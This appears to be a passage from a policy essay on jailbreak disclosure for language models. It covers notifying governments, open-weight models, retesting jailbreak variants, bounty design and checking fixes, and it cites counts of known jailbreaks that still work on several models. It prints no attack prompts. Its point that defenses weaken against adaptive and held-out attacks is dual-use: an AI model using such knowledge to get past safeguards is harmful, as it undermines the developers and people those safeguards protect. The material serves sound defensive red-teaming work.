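Telling a government early is useful if a jailbreak could help someone cause mass harm, because the government may know of threats that the developer doesn't. But the suspension of Fable 5 showed that officials may act on a report before anyone has agreed how serious it is, which may make developers less willing to share reports. A severity rating from an independent body would make early notice less risky for both sides. NDAs should let a researcher notify a government agency, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, since otherwise the developer alone decides what officials learn.

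Telling the developer first does less good for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Companies that host these models for customers can add their own classifiers, so they should get the report at the same time as the developer.

### Whether to report retests on variants

When developers announce a fix, any figure they give usually covers only the original jailbreak. The main reason to report results on variants too is that, in the experiments described earlier, defenses did worse against held-out attacks and often much worse against attackers who adapted to them.

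Developers can publish success rates and numbers of attempts without naming the variants that still work, since listing those would guide attackers to them. A good result could reassure people too much, because no test covers every variant, but the usual 99% figure for the original technique is more misleading.

One security company has published retests on a larger scale. Hall reports that 130 jailbreaks known to 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The drop from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 is about 92%, though the shortened testing of Fable 5 may exaggerate it. The count also covers only old attacks, so it would not include a new jailbreak, even one found in an hour.

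To make a retest informative, the developer could report success rates before and after the fix at each of the four distances described earlier, along with the change in false positives. If it asks the original reporter to attack the fix, it could also publish how many hours the new attempt took. AISI already works with OpenAI in rounds like this, so the main addition would be publishing the hours.

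Bounty rules can discourage people from finding and reporting variants of a jailbreak. Anthropic's software program pays one reward when several flaws have the same underlying cause, which is fair if the company can remove that cause with one change. If a jailbreak program used the same rule, someone who found five variants would earn no more than someone who stopped at one, and might save the other four for later. A developer could instead pay a smaller reward for each variant that gets past a fix, and use those variants to learn where the fix is too narrow. It would need to limit the number of rewards, since AI can write endless variations on a prompt.

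Outsiders also need a way to check the results after the developer changes the model. The developer could keep the old safeguards available to a few approved testers for a month or two so they can run the same new attacks on both versions.
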